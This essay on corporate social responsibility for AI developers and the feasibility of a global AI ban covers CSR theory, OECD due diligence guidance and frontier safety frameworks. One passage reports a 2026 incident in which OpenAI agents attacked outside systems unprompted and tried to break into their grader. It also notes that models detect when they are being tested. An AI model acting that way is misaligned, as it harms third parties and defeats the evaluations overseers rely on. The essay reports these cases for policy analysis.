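# Corporate social responsibility for AI, and whether a worldwide ban on AI development is feasible

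## What is being asked of AI companies, and what do their critics want instead?

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the view that a company is responsible for its effects on society beyond what law and profit require. In AI, it has come to mean that the companies building the most capable systems should look for harm their products may do, publish the rules under which they would withhold a product, and let their directors put safety ahead of revenue. Critics doubt that companies will do this when a competitor gains by not doing it. Some instead want every country to ban some or all AI development at the same time.

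The demands fall on a small number of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; their main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), firms headquartered in these two countries develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. A country in Britain's position can regulate what these firms sell to its citizens but has little say over what they build, which is one reason proposals for a ban tend to become proposals for a worldwide one.

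### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. A training algorithm sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific literature review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, divides AI development into stages. A company or a law could intervene at each stage.

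Developers begin by collecting text, images and other material from the internet and cleaning it. At this stage a company can remove private data or dangerous knowledge, and a legislature can set rules on copyright or the treatment of the people who label the data.

The next stage is pre-training, the main part of a training run. The model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of calculation. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, counted in FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run on 100,000 chips of about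 that speed, working for 90 days at 40 per cent of it, comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs of this size need buildings, power and a great many chips from few suppliers, so governments that want to limit AI tend to start with pre-training.

The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably behave as its developers want. In post-training, developers refine it on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, then test it and repeat. They add tools and filters to make a product, then deploy it, either only inside the company or to the public. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for misuse, update the model or switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, so the developer loses all three powers over those copies once the model is released.

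Controlling training runs is now a less complete way to control AI than it was, for two reasons. First, Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since the start of 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, neither of which is reflected in the size of the original run. Second, developers can use distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot improve on the most advanced models, but it does spread their capabilities to other models.

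### Which harms a company can undo

The harms range from the everyday to the catastrophic. The choice between corporate responsibility and a ban depends most on whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards.

Companies can often repair the harm they cause when they build or use AI. A lender that trains a model on its own past decisions may teach it to refuse the sort of people the lender used to refuse. Once the bias comes to light, the lender can reopen the cases, compensate the applicants and retrain the model. A developer whose contractors underpay data workers can pay those workers what they are owed. Harm from energy use is harder to repair, because a company can pay for the power lines it needs but can't easily reverse its emissions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* lists higher electricity prices and damage to communities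 and the environment among the effects the US bill's sponsors want to prevent.

Harm is harder to repair when customers misuse AI. Criminals already use it for fraud, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues regard these harms as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Even if a court awards damages to the victim of a fake image, it cannot retrieve every copy.

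Some harms cannot be remedied. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed one. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If a biological weapon started an epidemic, compensation would not undo the harm. Nor would it undo a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The Commons committee rightly lists weak safeguards for irreversible release and weak arrangements for liability and redress as separate gaps in British law, since better redress would help the borrower who was refused a loan but would not help withdraw a model that many people have already downloaded.

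There is disagreement about how seriously to take loss of control, and the evidence has changed. Bengio and colleagues, working from material published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that the episode hurt no one and cost little, but worries that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This is a forecast by a competitor of OpenAI, though it is based on an actual incident.

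If a harm cannot be remedied, a company has to act before it happens, and therefore before there is proof. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Testing before release is the obvious response, though it has become less dependable because models now more often detect that they are being tested. Supporters of corporate responsibility conclude that developers need better tests and more time, while supporters of a ban conclude that nobody should build the technology until the tests work.

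### From voluntary responsibility to a ban

Voluntary responsibility restricts AI development the least. Its main instrument is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia also signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

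Binding regulation gives a public authority the power to compel and punish companies. The Commons committee says that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, relies on companies' cooperation and so has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about incidents, or getting any action when its safety assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants ministers to close these gaps, address the lack of a power to halt deployment, and consider a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Under rules like these, a company may still train ever more capable models if it meets the conditions.

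Pacing goes further by deliberately slowing AI development by agreement, without necessarily stopping it. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies then coordinate on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. His chief concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely but objects to letting the industry police itself, and he points out that Amodei ran the company that was winning the race at the time.

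A pause is a temporary halt that ends at a set date or once some condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no fixed end date. The order from voluntary responsibility to ban reflects how much development each proposal would stop, not its legal force. Companies could in principle agree among themselves to pause, and a legislature could write pacing into law.

In under four years, campaigners have moved along this range from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The labs continued. Later that year the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, issued a statement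 on the risk of human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The call now has 71,390 signatures, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among the early signatories. Bills followed in 2026. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to AI data centres. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers backed a ban on superintelligence, which the government rejected (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American ban, which has "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

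People who argue about "banning AI" are often arguing about different bans. A ban on all AI would cover lenders' scoring models and hospitals' image readers as well as frontier systems. The leading campaigns have not asked for that. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not imply a halt to AI research in general or to products already on sale. A ban on frontier training forbids only the largest runs, or runs that would produce models beyond some level of capability, and leaves existing models in use. A ban on superintelligence forbids a particular result, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is the narrowest of these bans on paper, but developers may learn what a model can do only after training it, so a law against superintelligence would probably have to limit training too.

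The term "superintelligence" is used inconsistently. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, apply it to systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower threshold than in common usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, where the phrase can now refer to any AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write "AI". Here, "superintelligence" has its older, narrower meaning.

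### What "feasible" means

Opponents of a ban often conflate whether it is feasible with whether it is desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason concerns feasibility, since it assumes that some governments would refuse to join a ban or would cheat on it. The other two would be objections even if a ban worked perfectly.

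Feasibility also involves several questions. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, an early critique of the 2023 letter, raises most of them, though it considers only a six-month halt in the United States. Some of its objections apply more strongly than others to a worldwide ban. The objections suggest five tests, which the later sections discuss in turn.

- Can lawmakers define what the ban forbids? Brookings asked what measure of size a law would use, who would do the measuring, and whether developers could slip under the limit with methods that need less training.
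- Can the parties verify that the others are complying? Brookings thought violations "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to come by and have endless innocent uses, unlike uranium. That holds for small models. It is much less convincing for a run that occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.
- Would governments agree? An American moratorium would have no force abroad, and Brookings expected other countries to press on. A worldwide ban meets this objection only if the states that matter sign it, and in September 2026 the British government was against a ban and President Trump was resisting calls for greater oversight of any kind.
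- Can states enforce it at a tolerable cost? The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Beyond policing there is the price of benefits that arrive late or never, in drug development and medical diagnosis for instance. This price depends heavily on scope: a ban on all AI would forfeit tools that doctors already use, while a ban on superintelligence would forfeit only what more capable systems might have added.
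- Can they keep it up over time? Brookings foresaw a quarrel over what to do when the six months ran out. A ban without an end date avoids that particular quarrel and takes on a slower problem. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so a limit fixed in FLOP lets through stronger models each year unless somebody keeps lowering it.

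## What does corporate social responsibility require of a company that builds AI?

Economists and management scholars wrote the main theories of CSR between the 1950s and the 1990s, long before frontier AI models existed. They disagreed about whom a company answers to, and an AI developer would act differently depending on which theory it followed. Governments have since agreed on a procedure that a company can follow without settling that disagreement. The procedure suits many of the harms that AI causes, but not the ones that most worry supporters of a ban.

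### Whom a company answers to

The American economist Howard Bowen began the modern literature on corporate social responsibility with *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* (1953), which a council of Protestant and Orthodox churches had commissioned. His definition, quoted in *President Howard Bowen & Corporate Social Responsibility* (Caulkins, 2013), is vague: businessmen should follow policies that are "desirable in terms of the objectives and values of our society". According to *Making Better Uses of Classics?* (Gond and Badih, 2025), Bowen treated social responsibility as a way of regulating the economy, a possible middle course between free markets and socialism, and wanted to know whether it could deliver growth and social justice.

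Bowen considered several practical schemes, including changes to who sits on company boards, social audits of a company's conduct, and councils to oversee a whole industry. An AI developer that adopted them would bring outsiders onto its board, let auditors examine its effects on the public, and accept common rules with its competitors. The White House accord of September 2026, with its outside evaluators and independent board oversight, resembles part of this. Bowen also noticed that businessmen liked the doctrine of social responsibility partly because it was good publicity for capitalism, so he would probably have wanted to check a developer's claims against its audits.

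The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, rejected the idea of corporate social responsibility. He argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who goes further spends the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the workers' if wages fall. Friedman argued that this amounts to a tax, which nobody elected the executive to levy. Knowing how to run a company also doesn't mean knowing how to reduce inflation or poverty. The executive may also be unable to keep this up, because shareholders can fire a manager who lowers profits, and customers and staff can leave for less scrupulous competitors.

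Suppose a chief executive holds back a finished model for six months because it might endanger the public, although the company could legally sell it. On Friedman's view, the chief executive is taxing the shareholders, unless the delay also protects the company's long-run profits. This objection is weaker here than in most of Friedman's own examples, such as a company that holds down its prices to fight inflation. That company is contributing to a public goal, whereas the AI developer is declining to impose a risk on strangers who have not agreed to it. Friedman himself defended markets on the ground that all cooperation in them is voluntary and benefits everyone who takes part. However, his examples also included pollution, and he would have left it to the law to limit that.

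Friedman also answered people who think the law is too slow. He wrote that they have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. On his view, people who fear AI should go to the legislature, as the campaigners for a ban have done. Friedman made two exceptions. Proprietors may spend their own money as they like, and owners may found a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, comes close to the second exception, since its investors know the terms when they buy in.

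Carroll (1991), in *The Pyramid of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tried to combine profit and duty in a pyramid of four layers. Economic responsibilities are at the bottom, because a company that makes no profit cannot meet the others. Above them are legal responsibilities, then ethical ones (what society expects although no law requires it), then philanthropic ones. For an AI developer this would mean making money, obeying laws such as those on copyright and privacy, testing models for dangerous abilities even where no law demands it, and perhaps giving schools free access. Carroll called philanthropy "icing on the cake" and thought it the least important layer, so a developer cannot make up for careless testing by funding a university chair.

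Carroll believed that Friedman had already accepted three of the four layers of Carroll's pyramid (profit, law and ethical custom) and had only philanthropy left to reject. That argument works where a custom is settled, such as the one against lying to customers, but there is no settled custom about how sure a developer must be that a model will not help someone make a biological weapon. Carroll's ethical layer includes norms that are still forming, and Friedman's "custom" does not obviously include them, so their positions on AI are further apart than Carroll suggests. Carroll also admitted that the layers conflict and advised managers to look for decisions that satisfy all four at once, but a developer whose revenue depends on a model it ought not to release will not find such a decision.

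Freeman (1984) did much to popularise the word "stakeholder" in *Strategic Management*. He used it for anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its objectives. A frontier AI developer's stakeholders include its users and investors, the contractors who label its data, the writers whose books it trains on and the people who live near its data centres. They may also include criminals, since Freeman counted terrorists as stakeholders of some companies. By a "legitimate" stakeholder he meant one that deserved a manager's time, however inappropriate its demands. He deliberately set aside whether all stakeholders have an equal claim on the company.

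He argued that managers must take stakeholders into account if they want to be effective. He included people who are affected by a company but can't yet affect it, because groups that a company ignores may later acquire the power to hurt it. This is often good advice, as developers facing a campaign against data centres have found, but it gives them no reason to consider people who will never be able to hurt them, such as the victims of an epidemic. Carroll, who adopted the stakeholder idea, asked managers to weigh how justified a group's claim is as well as how powerful the group is. He wrote that three hundred employees about to lose their jobs have a better claim on a company's attention than a chamber of commerce about to lose a member.

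A later school, political CSR, observes that large companies already make decisions that people expect governments to make. Its supporters want companies to earn that role through open public debate. Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, of BI Norwegian Business School, have applied the idea to AI. Because citizens cannot easily debate systems that even specialists find opaque, they give developers a duty to share what they know with experts and non-experts, so that the public can debate what AI is for as well as how to make it safe. This only partly answers Friedman's complaint that nobody elected the executive, because the company still chooses what to do after the debate.

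### From theory to procedure

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these 31 principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. The company's responsibility is narrower but much firmer than anything Bowen proposed. It must avoid harming people's rights wherever it operates, even where the local government does not enforce them, and it cannot offset a failure by doing good elsewhere. To meet this responsibility, a company carries out due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking, reporting and remedying the harm it may cause.

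The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, uses the same process in its guidelines for multinational enterprises. It calls the wider aim responsible business conduct, which includes human rights, labour, the environment and other matters. On 19 February 2026 it published a version for AI, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes it as the only government-backed framework that covers the entire AI value chain, from the supply of data to the use of the finished product.

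The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. The first supplies inputs such as data, code, chips, cloud computing and money, so it includes venture capital funds as well as Nvidia. The second designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. The third uses them, and includes banks, manufacturers and shops that otherwise have little to do with technology. A large company may belong to all three. Google, for instance, designs chips, trains models and uses those models in its own business.

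A company's responsibilities also depend on how it is involved in a harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and remedy it. If it contributes, it should end its contribution, remedy its share and press the others involved to do the same. If it is linked to the harm only through a supplier or customer, it should use whatever influence it has over that company.

The OECD illustrates contribution to harm with a company that sells software for monitoring employees, including a feature that flags frequent complaints about the employer. A warehouse operator with a record of unlawful union-busting buys the software and uses the results to dismiss suspected organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because it designed a tool whose intended use was likely to do harm, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with that record. If a university had obtained the same tool to study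 productivity and then secretly monitored its staff, the seller would not have contributed, because it had no good reason to foresee the misuse.

### One release, taken through the six steps

A developer might train a model that finds security flaws in software better than most human specialists. The model could help defenders repair their programs, but it could also help attackers break into them. The OECD sets out six steps and expects companies to work on all of them continuously rather than one at a time.

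The developer should make responsible conduct part of its management before the model exists. Its board should take responsibility for AI risk, a senior manager should run the due diligence, and the company should write down how much risk it will tolerate (frontier developers publish similar documents, called safety frameworks). It also needs a channel for whistleblowers, a team that responds to incidents and a plan for withdrawing the model. The OECD suggests rewarding staff for following these policies, which matters because the sales team will want to sign up customers quickly.

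Next, the developer identifies the harm the model could do. It tests the model on software it has permission to attack, and asks outside specialists to do the same. It consults people who would suffer from an attack, such as hospital managers and the volunteers who maintain free code that other companies rely on. It also considers dangers that arise before release, including theft of the model and misuse by its own staff. Then it ranks the risks by likelihood and severity. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (whether it can be undone). An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers rates high on scale. A flaw in a program that runs on millions of servers rates high on scope, and publication of patients' records rates high on irremediability.

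A developer's involvement in harm varies by case. If its own agents break into outside systems unprompted, as OpenAI's did in 2026, the developer has caused the harm. If it sells unrestricted access to a customer with a history of hacking, it has contributed to the harm. If an employee of a carefully vetted bank misuses the model, the developer is probably only linked to the harm.

To prevent or reduce the harm, the developer can release the model gradually, check customers' identities, limit how many answers each one can get, filter requests and guard the weights against theft. It might first give access to maintainers of essential software, so that they can repair flaws before anyone else can use the model to look for them. It would have good reason to keep the model closed. The OECD also asks companies to consider a precaution's downsides. Delay has a serious one, because defenders without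 the model remain exposed to flaws that an attacker may find by other means. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the developer should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. A company that doubts it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller one.

After release, the developer tracks results. It might count how many customer-reported flaws it has fixed, how many of those flaws are used in attacks, and how often people get past the filters. Outside auditors can check the figures from time to time.

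An AI company communicates by publishing what its model can and cannot do, what the tests found, which risks it put first and why, and what incidents have occurred, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. It would privately tell software maintainers about unrepaired flaws. The OECD lets companies withhold information for security reasons and, with some exceptions, when disclosure might endanger their competitive position. The second allowance is generous to AI companies, whose test results and training methods are both commercially sensitive.

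The last step is remedy. If an attacker uses the model to lock a hospital's records after the developer ignored warnings about the attacker's account, the developer has contributed to the harm. It should try to return the hospital and its patients to where they would have been without the attack. It could help recover the records, pay compensation, apologise and close the route the attacker used. If the developer had not contributed and was only linked to the attack through a customer, it should instead press that customer to provide or support a remedy. A hospital that does not get a remedy can sue, or take the case to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs to mediate such disputes. Anyone may bring a case. The office publishes a final statement and can make recommendations, but it cannot impose fines.

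A developer could do all this in good faith and still choose to release the model to everyone, to a few customers or to nobody. The OECD lets each company decide how much risk to accept, which is the decision critics of corporate responsibility least want companies to make.

### Where the procedure fits badly

Ranking risks by likelihood and severity is hard when one of them is new. Suppose the developer expects a thousand small break-ins that cost $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. It also fears a single attack on a power grid that would cost $20 billion. The grid attack ranks below the break-ins if its chance is 1 in 1,000, for an expected cost of $20 million, and above them if its chance is 1 in 100, for an expected cost of $200 million. The order changes at 1 in 400, and for a new tool nobody has the data to tell whether the real chance is higher or lower. The OECD suggests looking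 at how people have misused similar systems, which helps with fraud because it has a long record, but helps much less with a new capability.

The OECD does not require this calculation. It expects a company to show that it is monitoring both rare, severe risks and common, milder ones, and that it is ready to respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. A company could therefore defend almost any order of priority. The UN Guiding Principles are stricter. Under them, companies should first address the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. A developer that followed them would start with the grid without needing to know the odds. It would still have to judge which catastrophes are real possibilities, or it would spend all its effort on imagined ones.

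Remedy has a different weakness. It requires surviving victims and an identifiable company that can pay them. If an attacker uses several models, or a downloaded copy that keeps no logs, the hospital may be unable to show whose model did the damage. After a severe epidemic or a loss of control over an AI system, the developer might no longer exist, and many of the people it owed might be dead.

The OECD describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and does not expect perfection. That standard is sensible when a company can repair the harm it causes, but a company that causes irreversible harm may not get another chance to improve.

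### Critics, and the case for a common framework

The guidance disappointed some of the groups that had lobbied for it. OECD Watch, which represents civil society organisations in the OECD's work on business conduct, complained that the guidance fails to set out the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, or to address repressive governments as users of AI. The trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC) was harsher, calling the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. Both were objecting to a deliberate choice by the OECD, which avoided a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date.

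Some of the criticism is overstated. The unions write that the guidance makes no reference to the risks workers face from AI, but the warehouse example is about those risks, and another example concerns data workers whose mental health suffers from labelling graphic images. The unions also say it doesn't mention stakeholders monitoring risks, but the OECD suggests a plan that would let them "assess and monitor" what a company is doing. The critics are right on the main point. The guidance is a long list of optional measures with little indication of which risk calls for which measure, so a union or a neighbourhood has little to hold a company to. The OECD's box of high-risk uses lists help with nuclear weapons alongside exam marking and CV sorting, without ranking them.

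OECD Watch still recommends that campaigners use the guidance, because it covers matters that other AI standards neglect, especially remedy and the involvement of affected people. The OECD's own comparisons support this. They list related provisions in 18 other laws, standards and frameworks for the first step, on policies and management, but seven for remedy. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American government's AI risk framework is among those seven.

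The number of existing frameworks is also the OECD's best argument for its own guidance. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026) points out that jurisdictions define risk management differently, so a company operating in several of them has to work out how their requirements overlap. A single process, cross-referenced to the other frameworks, would save the company from starting again in each country. All OECD members, which do not include China, back the guidance, as do 17 partner governments and the EU.

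Abelson and Bijelic also argue that responsible companies gain a competitive advantage by winning the trust of investors and customers. That is plausible for a company selling to hospitals or banks, which may ask about risk before they buy. Friedman would have replied that a company needs no doctrine of social responsibility to do what is already profitable. The hard case is a developer that would lose money by holding back a model while a competitor sells a similar one. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD keeps it separate from legal liability, so this developer can ignore it without penalty unless a legislature has made due diligence compulsory.

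Investors could supply some of the missing pressure. Many already judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, and some have begun to ask about AI too, such as whether a board oversees it and whether the company publishes its policy. The OECD advises investors to raise concerns with management, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, as a last resort, sell their holdings. Investors have a lot at stake, since venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024. A related idea, corporate digital responsibility, extends CSR to a company's handling of data and digital technology. It is useful to a retailer that buys AI tools, but for a company whose main product is AI, it means almost the same thing as CSR.

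So far investors have mostly asked for disclosure. Since 2022 the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has approached 44 companies, concentrating on those with no published principles for AI. The OECD credits the campaign with helping to persuade 14 more companies to announce principles. That brought the total in 2023 to 47 of the 150 companies assessed by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact. The total includes any company with published principles, whether or not it acts on them.

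## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have added more specific promises to their general principles, some made to governments and some published in their own documents. Outsiders can compare these promises with what the companies do. The most relevant one to the case for a ban is the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. The largest developers have made that promise in some form, and several have since weakened it.

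### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them, publish what their models can and can't do, research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House set up no way of monitoring any of this. The commitments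 also didn't require a company to withhold a model that did badly in its tests.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company could set the level for itself. Two of the signatories, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), had no published framework two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

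### How a safety framework works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, compares the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. The frameworks start with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards. The developer tests each new model against these thresholds and adds the matching safeguards if the model reaches one. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer should hold the model back or stop training a stronger one.

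Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to use filters to block dangerous requests to such models, with exemptions for trusted users. It also promises to keep searching for ways around the filters and to protect the models' weights from theft.

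Testing for this threshold is difficult. A developer can ask the model questions that only a specialist could answer, but this does not measure how much the model would help a novice. A human uplift trial measures this more directly. The developer gives one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary sources, then compares how far each gets with a harmless version of the task. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models they assessed.

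Other thresholds are hard even to define. Anthropic's models would cross its threshold for automating AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Suppose developers normally use three times more computing power each year and get three times more out of each operation, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. This is more exact than most thresholds, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised for rarely containing numbers. But Anthropic itself still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

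Somebody must also have the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. The reviewers could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could halt a release independently of its executives, and they found that xAI had not defined who decides. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approves of the latest revision of the framework overall but calls its new section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment.

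### Would a company stop if its rivals did not?

Anthropic's original safety policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. This promise did not depend on what other developers were doing. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

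Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on the automation of AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal its model weights and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious research projects on this kind of security, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, and publish its findings for outside review. It could keep these promises without achieving the security it recommends. It has also promised to follow the stricter recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

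Anthropic defends withdrawing its promise to pause by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it would have been equally reasonable in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of the policy and already had larger competitors. A promise to pause only matters when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that time to come. It did so openly, and it had always described the policy as a living document. Many outsiders nevertheless consider the commitment broken, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that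 some of them now regard any laboratory's safety commitments as worthless.

OpenAI made its change earlier. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it would not deploy a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that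 the framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024, most recently version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) described version 3.0 as a way to match its precautions to the severity of each risk, and version 3.1 adds another class of thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and they reached a similar verdict on Meta.

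None of the three leading developers now unconditionally promises to stop if its rivals continue. The reviewers said Anthropic's retreat in particular had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", because every developer can now cite the others to justify its own position. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause under certain conditions, chiefly that their competitors join it.

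### The Paris Call

The newest promises date from 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies as signatories that day. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia). Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

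Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on either list. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they can't have been objecting to voluntary declarations in general.

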